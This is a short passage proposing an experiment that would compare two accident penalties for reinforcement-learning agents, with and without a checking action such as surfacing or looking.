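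A similar experiment could compare the two penalties. Both agents would use the same algorithm, training time and observations, including an estimate of their own uncertainty. The researchers would train each agent at many penalty weights and compare the rewards of agents that had equally many accidents. They would also need to run the experiment with and without an action like surfacing or looking, because the parcel robot's choices suggest that the result depends on whether the agent can check before it commits.
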